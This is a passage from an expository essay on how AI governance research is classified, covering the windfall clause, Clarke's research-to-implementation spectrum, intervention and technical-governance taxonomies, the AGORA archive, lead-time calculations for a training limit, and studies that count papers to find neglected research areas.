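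The report also covers more than one stage of the spectrum. It starts with strategic questions, such as whether AI could leave many people unemployable and concentrate wealth among a few shareholders. An appendix begins to develop policy by sketching three systems for distributing the money. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended that experts and the public help work out the clause's exact terms, which were still unsettled.

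In 2023, Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* brought the idea to a general audience. By then, three of the proposal's six authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Both companies could adopt the proposal, but this doesn't show that the three promoted it there.

The idea later became a subject of research again. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) treated the clause as one way to share AI's benefits between countries. They pointed out that earlier benefit-sharing agreements had mixed results. For example, poorer countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't receive the benefits in return, such as products for fighting pandemics. They suggested further research on how to make AI benefit-sharing fairer.

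Company boards and politicians took up related plans in 2026. In October, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. The fund has a similar purpose to the windfall clause, but the commitment is in shares instead of profits and has no windfall threshold. The shares would go to a new entity within the company, while under the windfall clause the body that distributes the money would have a contract with the company. Anthropic had not yet decided how its fund would be governed.

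Other plans would involve the government. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes a bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders in June, that would make AI companies pay a 50% levy in shares. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*, OpenAI's leaders suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a public fund. They modeled the idea on Alaska's permanent fund, which invests oil revenue and pays dividends to residents.

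None of these plans adopts the terms of the windfall clause, and their resemblance to it doesn't show that it inspired them. On Clarke's spectrum, they are separate plans that serve a similar goal. Someone tracking the goal of sharing AI wealth would conclude that it had come fairly close to implementation by late 2026, but O'Keefe and colleagues' plan had advanced much less clearly.

### Ideas that flow backwards, and motives that differ

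Clarke acknowledges that insight also flows from policy back to research, although the spectrum can give the impression that it flows only the other way. Researchers need to know which proposals are politically feasible, and advocates often learn something that leads them to redraft a policy. Practical failures can also raise research questions. The outdated thresholds in SB 1047, for example, give researchers on question C a reason to study how to keep a training limit current.

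Work can also start at a middle stage. Clarke thinks tactics research may be worthwhile before anyone has identified its goal as a priority, because researchers learn about the subject and help build an academic field. The stages are therefore more useful as labels for what a piece of work is meant to do than as steps that every idea goes through in order. In 2022, one reader of the scheme doubted that any AI governance idea had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation.

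A more serious objection concerns motive. Clarke meant the scheme to cover work by people who care about AI's very long-term effects, and listed organisations that do each kind of work. But many people at those organisations have other reasons for doing it. The objector roughly estimated that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology shared this concern, more but still a minority at DeepMind and OpenAI, and most or all of the staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Clarke agreed with the objection.

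If the lists are used to measure the field, counting everyone at these organisations would overstate how many people work on long-term risks, while counting only those with the right motive would leave out others whose work is equally useful. An organisation's work can also span several stages. Clarke says that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly works on tactics, policy development and advocacy, but he counts its research on the semiconductor supply chain as strategy.

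A coder usually can't tell an author's motive from a paper. Two lawyers could write almost identical papers on competition law and AI, one to prevent a catastrophe and the other to help companies avoid fines. The stages don't depend on motive, so the simplest solution is to keep them and drop the requirement about motive.

### A map of seventeen activities

A later map of AI governance covers the applied end in much more detail. It divides the field into 17 activities and links them through three pathways:

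- **Hard governance:** Research leads to policy recommendations, lobbying, laws, regulations and sometimes technical standards. Companies' compliance staff then translate these into rules for the people who build AI.
- **Industry-wide self-governance:** Companies form a coalition and agree on norms or standards, which each then applies internally.
- **Company self-governance:** Employees, investors or other insiders build support for a change in their own company's policies.

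About half of the 17 activities would count as implementation on Clarke's spectrum, including lawmaking, standard-setting, corporate compliance and a company's testing of its own products. The list's finer categories help to classify the Anthropic pledge, for example, because the stockholder vote belongs to corporate governance and the announcement to public relations.

The map also divides research by breadth. "Macro strategy" covers the field's overall goals and dynamics, while "applied research" covers specific subjects such as AI and unemployment. Clarke warns against confusing this division with the one between goals and plans. Dividing by breadth also gives less guidance on the order of work, because a researcher can study AI and immigration policy without first understanding the whole field, whereas tactics research ultimately needs a goal from somewhere.

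Policy evaluation is the most useful addition for classifying research. Suppose a state passes a law on chatbots and children in 2026, and in 2029 economists measure whether it reduced harm. Their study is still research, but it comes after implementation, and Clarke's spectrum has no obvious place for it. On the map, evaluation leads back to applied research or new recommendations, which turns the line into a loop. According to the map, evaluation is often politicised, and some governments don't evaluate their policies at all.

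The map's creators rated their understanding of several corporate activities as low, and they left military governance, trade and a few other areas for later work. The map therefore covers only part of question C, since checking compliance with a limit on training would probably involve national security and trade in chips. The creators agreed with a reader that the media can influence AI governance, but said they had not seen enough evidence of significant influence to include the media.

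### The four questions under each scheme

The example questions fit these schemes better than they fit "near-term" and "long-term", but several belong in more than one category.

| Question | By subject | By contribution | By stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liability for chatbot harm | Mostly out of scope | All three kinds | Tactics research to implementation |
| B. Algorithmic scoring and inequality | AI politics, if the effects are extreme | Problem-clarifying | Exploratory strategy research |
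| C. Verifying a training limit | Mainly AI politics | All three kinds | Tactics research |
| D. Control of superhuman AI | Ideal governance | Problem-clarifying or prescriptive | Strategy research |

Question A seems marginal to Dafoe's agenda, because a lawsuit about one child is not an extreme risk in his sense. But one view of safety that Dafoe lists is that accidents will lead to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation, which will then give companies the right incentives. A study of whether the suits against OpenAI changed how companies design chatbots would be relevant to the agenda as evidence about that view.

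Liability appears in all three parts of the LawAI review. Maas lists the European Union's proposed AI liability directive among the rules that AI faces by default, liability law among the tools that legislatures could use, and reform of contract and tort law among the proposals. Liability recurs because the review sorts research by type of contribution, and papers on the same question can contribute in different ways. A paper that explains current law clarifies the problem, one that compares possible liability rules identifies options, and one that argues for a duty of care is prescriptive.

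Question A also fits Clarke's scheme poorly, because courts will decide much of it. Judges don't usually wait for researchers to agree on a goal and advocates to present a policy, so a ruling can set a rule for the whole industry before anyone has done those earlier stages.

Question B is the hardest to place by stage. It is about what will happen and proposes nothing, so it counts as exploratory strategy research if the answer could change people's goals. Under Clarke's original requirement, its author would also have to care about the very long term, and someone who measures the long term in centuries might not count a fifty-year effect as long-term. Under Maas's criteria, B needs only to offer a usable lesson.

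Question C involves all of Dafoe's clusters. Whether inspectors can detect a large training run is a technical question, while who should run the inspections and how to stop those people from abusing their power are partly questions of ideal governance. Dafoe deals with verification mainly under AI politics, where he compares four kinds of international body. The first and weakest only sets safety standards. The second also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations, the third can enforce the rules itself, and the fourth controls the dangerous technology directly. Question C is mostly about the second kind.

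By stage, C is tactics research because it takes the limit as given and looks for a way to check compliance. But its findings could also matter for strategy, since a limit might no longer be worth pursuing if researchers found that states could easily hide large training runs.

Question D fits ideal governance well. Its place in the LawAI review depends on how the researcher answers it. An account of whose values should count would go under ethics and political theory, in the problem-clarifying part, while a plan for a multinational organisation to control the most advanced AI would be prescriptive.

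### How scope changes the result

A scheme's scope determines which papers it sorts. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of research on governing AI agents, is much narrower than Maas's. It searched literature from 2020 to 2025 for phrases such as "agentic AI governance" and found about 995 works specifically about AI governance. It excluded research on generative, conversational and traditional AI. It also excluded physical devices such as driverless vehicles and drones, on the grounds that these devices needed a different kind of governance.

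Liability is one of that review's main topics, but the review would exclude a paper on question A because a chatbot is conversational AI. It would include a paper on who pays when an AI agent makes an unauthorised purchase. Maas would probably include both, along with a history of nuclear inspections that never mentions AI. That history would also be useful for Dafoe's agenda, since he recommends learning from earlier arms control agreements. Of all these papers, Clarke's original scheme would include only those whose authors were concerned about the very long term.

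The scope of a review can also change the apparent balance of a field. Suppose a reviewer finds 100 papers on AI, of which 50 clarify the problem, 30 identify options and 20 make recommendations. The reviewer then adds 100 historical studies of other technologies, all of which count as clarifying the problem. The share of papers that make recommendations falls from 20% to 10%, although their number is still 20. Maas notes that there is more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. This may well be true, but a count that included the historical studies would exaggerate the difference.

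Recent agendas may use none of these divisions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that communities own or manage together, arranges its research questions by the principles of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share resources. One principle is that penalties should increase with the seriousness of the offence. Most current arrangements for sharing AI can only exclude people who break the rules, which is too blunt to sustain cooperation. The agenda therefore calls for research on how licences, records of contributions and reputation systems could be combined into milder penalties. That research would count as ideal governance for Dafoe, option-identifying work for Maas and tactics research for Clarke, but a reader couldn't tell from any of those headings that it is about penalties.

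## Sorting research by type of intervention

Someone looking for research on penalties needs a scheme that sorts studies by the action they would support. Such an action, or intervention, has four parts: who acts, which lever they use, what they act on, and when in an AI system's life they act. A lever is a means of shaping AI, such as a law, a technical standard, funding or control of computing hardware. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* divides a system's life into six stages taken from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The stages are planning, collecting data, building the model, testing it, deployment, and operation and monitoring.

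| Question | Who acts | Lever | What they act on | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liability for chatbot harm | Attorneys general, parents and courts | Consumer and liability law | A company's chatbot and its sales claims | After deployment |
| B. Algorithmic scoring and inequality | Not stated (a legislature, say) | Not stated (yearly bias audits, say) | Scoring software | Before and during use |
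| C. Verifying a training limit | States and their inspectors | Checks on chips and data centres | Large training runs | Building the model |
| D. Control of superhuman AI | The open question | Depends on who acts | AI beyond human experts | Any stage |

A and C contain enough of an intervention to classify. A paper on B fits only if its author also proposes a remedy, such as the audits in the table. In D, researchers want to find out who should act. Sorting by intervention therefore suits work on options and proposals better than work that clarifies a problem.

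### Actors, levers and pathways

In his review for LawAI, Maas uses "key actor" for anyone whose decisions will greatly affect the outcome of advanced AI, either directly or by strongly influencing others' decisions. Key actors have levers, which can change the AI that people build, the conditions in which they build it, or another actor's choices. A pathway to influence is a way for other people, including those who are not key actors, to affect whether and how a key actor uses a lever. He uses "asset" for a resource that helps with this, such as a technical finding, a network of advocates or a worked-out proposal.

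For question C, the makers of the most advanced chips are key actors in any limit on training, because there are very few of them. One of their levers is "stock-and-flow accounting", or tracking how many chips exist and where they go. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models. If it recorded every buyer, and the buyers reported every resale, inspectors would know which data centres had enough chips to break the limit.

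Nvidia has little commercial reason to keep such a register, but the American government could influence it by making the register a condition of export licences. Officials would first need a workable design, which researchers could provide through technical advice or a draft rule. A paper on how to run the register would be an asset because officials could use it to write an export rule that obliges Nvidia to keep one, and inspectors could then use the register to check the limit.

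The same export rule is a lever in a paper about the government and a pathway in a paper about Nvidia, and Maas lists government regulation as both. This is not a problem for a reader who wants to know how influence works, but someone classifying papers would need to know which actor each paper treats as the last in the chain of influence.

Identifying the key actors also takes care. Maas reports that Intel has 62% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip most used to train AI, and that Nvidia has 20%. Those shares probably include the basic graphics chips in ordinary computers, where Intel is strong. Someone who used them to decide which company could enforce a limit on AI training would choose the wrong one.

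### The technical governance grid

Many levers depend on technology that doesn't exist yet or doesn't work well enough. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sort research on this technology with a grid, most recently in a version published in April 2025. Along one side are six capacities, or things that people who govern AI need to be able to do:

- **Assessment:** evaluating AI systems and their effects on society.
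- **Access:** reaching the systems, data and information that outsiders need to examine.
- **Verification:** checking whether claims about an AI system are true.
- **Security:** protecting the parts of a system from theft, misuse and tampering.
- **Operationalization:** turning principles and laws into technical procedures and standards.
- **Ecosystem monitoring:** following how AI development and its effects change.

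The other side of the table lists four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply to all four, so the table gives examples only for the other capacities.

| | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding problematic data | Telling types of computing job apart | Reliable tests of models | Measuring effects on society |
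| **Access** | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Reducing inequality in who has computing power | Letting outsiders study models | Access to records of use |
| **Verification** | Proving what data a model learned from | Checking where chips are and what they do | Proving that a model has a stated property | Audits that others can check |
| **Security** | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant chips | Preventing theft of models | Detecting attacks on systems in use |

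In the grid, "target" means a part of the technology. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses it for the people or organisations who must comply with a rule, alongside "proposers" who draft the rule, "enforcers" who oversee compliance and "monitors" who track whether it works. For example, the target of a training limit is computing power in the grid but an AI company on the map.

Question C belongs mainly under verification of computing power, which deals with where chips are and what they are computing. Reuel and colleagues give six example research questions for that cell.

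The basic idea for checking a chip's location is simple. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a message from a trusted server after t seconds, its distance d from the server must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Several servers could narrow this down, though real networks add delays that make the estimate looser. The chip also needs a secret key to sign its answers, because otherwise its owner could leave some other machine near the server to reply in its place.

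Knowing where chips are helps inspectors decide where to look, but a data centre may have thousands of chips for legal reasons. Inspectors would also need to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary use of a finished model, preferably without seeing the company's secrets. A chip might, for instance, keep a signed log of how much computing each job used. Reuel and colleagues note that some of the necessary firmware (the basic software built into hardware) is missing and that the checks add overhead. Research for this cell would therefore include writing the firmware, measuring how much it slows the chips, and trying to cheat it.

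That work isn't enough to answer question C. The location check is worthless if a chip's owner can copy its secret key, and preventing this is a security problem. Distinguishing types of computing job falls under assessment. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the capacities overlap and don't cover everything, so a funder who wants a working inspection system would have to support several cells together.

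The grid is for technical work, so it has no cell for political questions, such as who should send the inspectors and what happens to a state that turns them away. Reuel and colleagues also describe the governance of computing power as a blunt instrument. Even a well-enforced limit on training can block a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

### AGORA's taxonomy of laws and policies

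AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown, has a taxonomy that separates a problem from the means of dealing with it. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe its five domains:

- **Risk factors:** features of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias or poor security.
- **Harms:** the consequences, such as injury or financial loss.
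- **Governance strategies:** what a document requires or encourages, such as testing, disclosure or a new institution.
- **Incentives for compliance:** what people gain by obeying or lose by disobeying, such as subsidies or fines.
- **Application domains:** the sectors where people use the AI, such as transport or medicine.

The domains contained 77 codes when the archive launched in July 2024. One of the sample texts bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. Annotators would code this rule for bias as a risk factor and for evaluation as a strategy. They consider only a document's operative text, so a bill that mentions AI only in its preamble doesn't qualify for the archive. They also divide very large laws, such as the annual American defence act, into separate entries.

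A second annotator reviews each document and discusses disagreements with the first. Arnold and colleagues tested this process by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. Average agreement was 0.83 on a statistic that corrects for chance, but agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. Some tags may therefore be much less reliable to search by than others.

According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers have classified over 1,000 of the documents under additional taxonomies, which include actors, lifecycle stages and legislative status. Together with AGORA's own codes, these cover all four parts of an intervention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with the deployment and monitoring stages. That could be a reason to study how lawmakers might intervene at earlier stages, such as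 data collection.

The archive is good for finding interventions to study. Arnold and colleagues suggest asking whether laws match the problems they name with suitable remedies, and whether provisions for monitoring or enforcement lead to successful implementation. However, as of July 2024 the tags applied to whole documents. A law tagged for bias and fines might impose the fines for something else, so a researcher would have to read it before counting it as a case of fining companies for bias.

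It is much harder to infer anything about research from these tags. An archive of laws may contain nothing on a topic with a large literature. This could easily happen with question C, because researchers can work on verifying a training limit before any state adopts one. The archive also leaves out unwritten practice, which people study too. ETO, the observatory that runs the archive, warns in its *Documentation* against drawing broad conclusions about Britain or China from the archive's few British and Chinese documents.

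Someone could apply the codes to papers instead of laws, but the codes would leave out the most important thing about a paper, which is its claim. A study that finds bias audits fail and one that proposes stricter audits would both get the tags for bias and evaluation. Unlike a law, which requires something, a paper makes a claim about what would happen or what people should do, so a scheme for research needs at least one more field, for the type of claim. The codes don't transfer perfectly between classifications of laws either. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* found matching attributes in its own framework for only 29 of the 78 AGORA tags that existed by then.

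### When a remedy can be in place

"Near-term" and "long-term" can also refer to the intervention. Gasser and Almeida (2017), in *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, place three layers between society and AI applications. The technical layer at the bottom consists of algorithms and data, with principles for handling them. The ethical layer above it consists of principles for all kinds of AI, many drawn from human rights. In the social and legal layer at the top, people create institutions and decide who is responsible for regulating AI.

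An example of a problem in the ethical layer is an insurer whose software charges some customers more because of their age or gender, which violates the principle of equal treatment. A technical response might be a standard for the data such software uses, and a legal response might be a regulator with the power to certify the software.

Gasser and Almeida thought that people could concentrate on standards and principles in the near term, and that states could legislate for mature applications in the mid and long term. Their time horizon is based on when a measure can be ready, which may differ from when the harm occurs. For example, insurance software could overcharge people now, while the law against it is years away. A paper on that law is near-term by harm and long-term by remedy. A paper on a standard that engineers could finish next year, for AI that doesn't exist yet, would be long-term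 by harm and near-term by remedy.

The proposed order is plausible because technical and ethical principles can give legislators a starting point. But detailed technical rules can also follow the law. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Maas records, standards organisations have the task of writing standards for the legislation.

A search for "layers" can also turn up schemes that use the word differently. Gasser and Almeida's social and legal layer is about institutions, whereas a more recent scheme in Lawfare divides up the technology and its uses, with products such as ChatGPT in a "social layer" and the models behind them in a "logical layer".

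### Lead time and durability

An intervention's lead time is how long it takes from the start of work until it has an effect. This includes research, political agreement and implementation. Its durability is how long it stays effective after that. Suppose people expect a harm in year T, and the remedy has lead time L and durability D. If they start in year s, the remedy works from s + L until s + L + D. It is in force when the harm arrives only if

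T − L − D ≤ s ≤ T − L.

Research can therefore start too late, or so early that the remedy is outdated by the time anyone needs it.

Suppose states expect to need a training limit in 2040, which is Erdil's median date for full automation. The other numbers here are invented. Engineers need three years to develop a reliable check for chips and two more to get it into production, and then it takes five years for older chips to go out of use. Diplomats negotiate a treaty at the same time, which takes eight years. After both are done, the new inspectorate needs two years to hire and train its staff. The lead time is

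L = max(3 + 2 + 5, 8) + 2 = 12 years,

so work has to start by 2028. Now compare a problem expected in 2032, such as a new type of AI toy that misleads children. If a regulator can ban a misleading feature within two years, work on it can wait until 2030. The training limit deals with a problem eight years further away, but needs attention two years sooner.

The result depends heavily on the estimates. Maas mentions that states spent nearly 20 years, from 2004, negotiating a treaty on biodiversity outside national jurisdiction. If a treaty on training took 20 years, L would be 22 and states would have had to start by 2018. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and states need the limit by then, the original 12-year plan should have started in 2015. States would have to use quicker and cruder measures, such as sending people to the largest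 data centres.

Durability affects which parts of the plan to start early. A treaty might state the limit as a fixed amount of computing. Suppose a dangerous model needs k times that amount when states set the limit, and better algorithms divide the requirement by g every year. The limit then protects people for

D = ln(k) / ln(g) years.

With k = 10 and g = 3, that is about 2.1 years. A number agreed in 2028 would be obsolete by 2031, long before the inspectors started work. The ability to inspect would stay useful much longer, because inspectors can check whatever number is current. States could build that ability before choosing the number, then revise the number regularly.

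This fits the general advice in *AI & Policy 1/3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that draws on British policymaking. It recommends fixing what should stay constant and letting later officials adapt the rest. Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, sets carbon targets without specifying how to meet them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences. The post's author favours building institutions over writing detailed rules for transformative AI, but offers mostly anecdotal evidence and admits a possible bias towards the policy areas they know best.

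Another reason to start early is the "Collingridge dilemma", which a New America paper applies to AI. By the time the risks of a technology become a political priority, society may depend on it too much to change course. Maas's historical cases include a review of nearly 100 environmental issues, which concluded that false alarms were rare but fear of them had often delayed action.

But Maas also lists technologies that lawyers took up too soon, such as weather modification and deep seabed mining, which took much longer to develop than expected. *AI & Policy 1/3* advises waiting if a policy could help or harm depending on an unsettled question. These cautions apply more to adopting a rule than to studying one. In the example, the first three years are spent developing a check for chips, and states could still decide not to use it. A long lead time is therefore a better argument for early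 research than for early legislation.

An index of research could record the lead time next to the expected date of the harm. The lead time would also need revising, since a crisis can speed up a treaty and a change of government can stop one.

### One lever, many problems

Arnold and colleagues found that the median document in AGORA had 8 codes, and one had 43. Research papers are also likely to fit several categories, because a single intervention can serve several purposes. A method for checking the location of chips could help states verify a training limit, American officials enforce export controls, and a company trace stolen hardware. A scheme that sorts papers by problem would have to list work on this method under only one of these problems or count it three times. Sorting by intervention keeps the work together, but someone interested only in training limits might never find it.

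The purposes may also conflict. Reuel and colleagues warn that tools for governing AI can be dual-use, meaning usable for harm as well as good. A government that can locate every chip could use that information to watch or pressure companies it dislikes. Whether research on location checks contributes to safety then depends on who ends up with the tool, which the researcher may not control.

A lever can help with several problems, so a database can store levers and problems separately and link each lever to the problems it might help with. Choosing the links still requires judgment, because almost any lever has some connection to almost any problem, and recording every connection would make the database useless for searching. One reasonable rule is to record a link only if the paper explains how the lever would reduce the problem.

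### Levers that exist only on paper

A state can have a legal power and be unable to use it. Export controls forbid sending certain chips to certain countries, but Reuel and colleagues point out that officials may have no way to know where a chip is after it leaves. A list of policy interventions would include export controls whether or not officials can enforce them. If they can't, the useful research is on how to verify where chips are, and another paper on which countries to restrict would add little.

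Classifications of laws tend not to show how the laws work in practice. Hung and colleagues include proposed documents as well as enacted ones, and they warn that extensive coverage of a risk doesn't guarantee effective governance. The codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records whether a public body has formal enforcement powers, whether or not it currently uses them on AI. That makes countries easier to compare, but a privacy regulator that has never opened a case about AI gets the same entry as one that regularly fines AI companies.

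Sometimes an existing legal power is too narrow for a proposed intervention. In a memorandum, LawAI examined whether the American government could oversee AI hardware and development under existing law, since new federal legislation might be months or years away. It concluded that existing powers were unlikely to support a complete and effective system. They may still allow parts of one, so a paper on how officials can use them is about an intervention the government can actually make, unlike a paper that assumes officials can use them to license every large model.

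Maas describes "empty" international institutions, which states create with mandates that may leave them little capacity to make or carry out policy, and gives the United Nations Forum on Forests as an example. A proposal for an AI inspectorate would need to specify its budget, its staff and its right to enter data centres before anyone could judge whether it would be able to carry out inspections.

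The obstacle may also be a law with a different purpose. In the late 2000s, the United States wanted to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons and had electronic locks that could prevent unauthorised use. But American law barred exporting the locks to states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan had not joined, so the transfer never took place.

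## How a taxonomy is used to find research gaps

To look for gaps in AI policy research, a funder can choose a body of work, define categories by subject or by lever, assign each paper to one, count the papers in each category, and compare the counts with some measure of need. The comparison is essential because a low count only shows that few people write about a topic, and most conceivable questions don't need many papers.

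### Choosing, coding and counting

The choice of which papers to classify can decide the result. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook addiction and loss of skills as AI risks, counted over 2,000 in 2025 alone, about 12% of that year's papers. It covered the same three conferences plus computational linguistics conferences, which may explain some of the difference, but the two analyses probably also defined "safety" differently.

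*Whose Safety?* (2026) also found that the topics of AI ethics papers vary by venue. Almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES, conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Someone who counted only NeurIPS and ICML papers would conclude that hardly anyone studies accountability.

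Language models usually assign texts to categories when the count is large. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested 13 models on texts from 14 political science studies, using themselves as the human coders. Given the same written instructions, all the models except an older one agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Models tended to disagree on the same texts as people did, and clearer instructions helped both. This suggests that the wording of the categories now matters more than whether a person or a capable model applies them.

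Small categories remain vulnerable to coding errors, whoever makes them. Suppose a share p of all papers truly belongs in a category. If the coder recognises a fraction s of these and wrongly adds a fraction f of the others, the reported share is

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

With p = 2%, s = 90% and f = 3%, the reported share is 4.7%, more than twice the true share. An error rate that sounds low could therefore hide a real gap. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related problem, in which replacing reference labels with a model's labels can change whether a difference between two groups of texts is statistically significant.

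Percentages can also mislead when a field grows quickly. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. If there were 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6% would also be six papers, so the topic's share would have fallen even though its yearly output was the same as in 2020.

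### Measuring need

One way to measure need is to ask experts how dangerous each problem is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds and could revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards.

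How dangerous a risk is gives only a rough guide to how much research it needs, because the best response to a well-understood danger may be to spend money or enforce a law. A second set of ratings, in which the experts assumed that people would adopt pragmatic safeguards, helps a little. Only five risks stayed above 10% under that assumption, including extreme concentration of power and the combination of inequality and unemployment. The case for research into new remedies is stronger for these five, because the known remedies would leave so much risk.

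O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about research directly. They listed 105 technical areas, and 53 specialists rated the ones they knew from 1 to 5. "Importance" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and "tractability" that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The score for each area was

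promise = importance × tractability.

Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 out of 25 (5.00 for importance × 4.25 for tractability). But only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. The whole survey collected 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance research, so a funder can't compare these scores with a count of policy papers.

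### Papers from eleven institutions

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used counts of papers to argue that researchers neglect AI products already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

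A keyword filter, with words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "evaluation", removed about half of these. A language model then checked which of the rest were really about safety and reliability, leaving 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Using titles and abstracts, a model put each paper into exactly one of eight categories:

- **Testing and evaluation:** measuring what models can do and where they fail.
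- **Alignment:** making models behave as people intend, before release.
- **Post-deployment risks and model traits:** effects of products in use, including addictiveness, persuasion and excessive agreement with users.
- **Ethics and bias:** unfair treatment and harm to marginalised groups.
- **Multi-agent and agentic safety:** problems with AI agents and their interactions.
- **Interpretability and transparency:** explaining how models reach their outputs.
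- **Policy and governance:** laws, standards and institutions.
- **Privacy and security:** protecting data and preventing attacks.

To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each one among its authors' institutions. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and an eighth of the universities'.

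The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation. They consistently gave low priority to policy and to post-deployment risks, and academics had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords from eight areas where they thought deployed AI carried high risks. The counts below are adjusted for authorship.

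| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Commerce, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas accounted for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or emotional relationships with AI, and only four on the moderation and filtering that products rely on for safety.

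The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI research, most of which is not about safety. Strauss and colleagues also report what share of each area's papers count as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Those shares imply that the eight areas make up roughly 16% of the safety and reliability papers. That share may still be too small, but it looks much less like total neglect.

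The coding rules also lower some counts. The search terms for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper on chatbots that give patients advice. Several well-cited papers on flattery and persuasion were classified under alignment, although the definition of post-deployment risks names both traits. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted them separately in the keyword search. In a rough check with two language models, they also found that 15–35% of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems in use. They report no rate of agreement between the model that assigned the categories and human coders.

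The largest limitation is that "governance research" here means technical and applied work on safety and reliability. Only one of the eight categories covers policy and governance in the usual sense. A law professor's article on question A, about liability for a chatbot that harms a child, would be in the sample only if the author worked at one of the eleven institutions and used a term such as "language model" in the title or abstract. Most work on question C from think tanks that study arms control would also be missing.

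Strauss and colleagues had no formal measure of need and relied partly on lawsuits to show which risks were already serious. They cite nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers and found about five papers on copyright. But lawyers who write about copyright publish mainly in law journals, so the count may have missed their work. The same caution applies to addiction, which *Brainrot* also calls overlooked after counting papers at technical conferences. Psychologists who study compulsive use of chatbots usually publish elsewhere.

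The study is good evidence that these companies publish little about how their products affect people. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They point out that outsiders can't easily fill the gap because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems, and they want companies to give vetted researchers access to those records, with protection from liability. Access would help whatever the exact percentages are, because even a well-funded university team has little to study without it.

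### Federal documents and expert ratings

Hung and colleagues made a more formal comparison with need, but they counted laws and policies instead of papers. For each risk and economic sector, they took the vulnerability rating v that the Delphi experts had given on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share c of federal documents on that risk that also mention the sector. The divergence is

(v − 1) / 4 − c.

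For fraud in finance, v is 5 and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, and it had the largest overall divergence of the 14 sectors. Its divergence was still the largest when Hung and colleagues left out AI welfare, which none of the 684 documents mentions. When they added a measure of how much detail the documents gave, finance and healthcare had the largest divergences, and the divergences for national security and the information sector widened.

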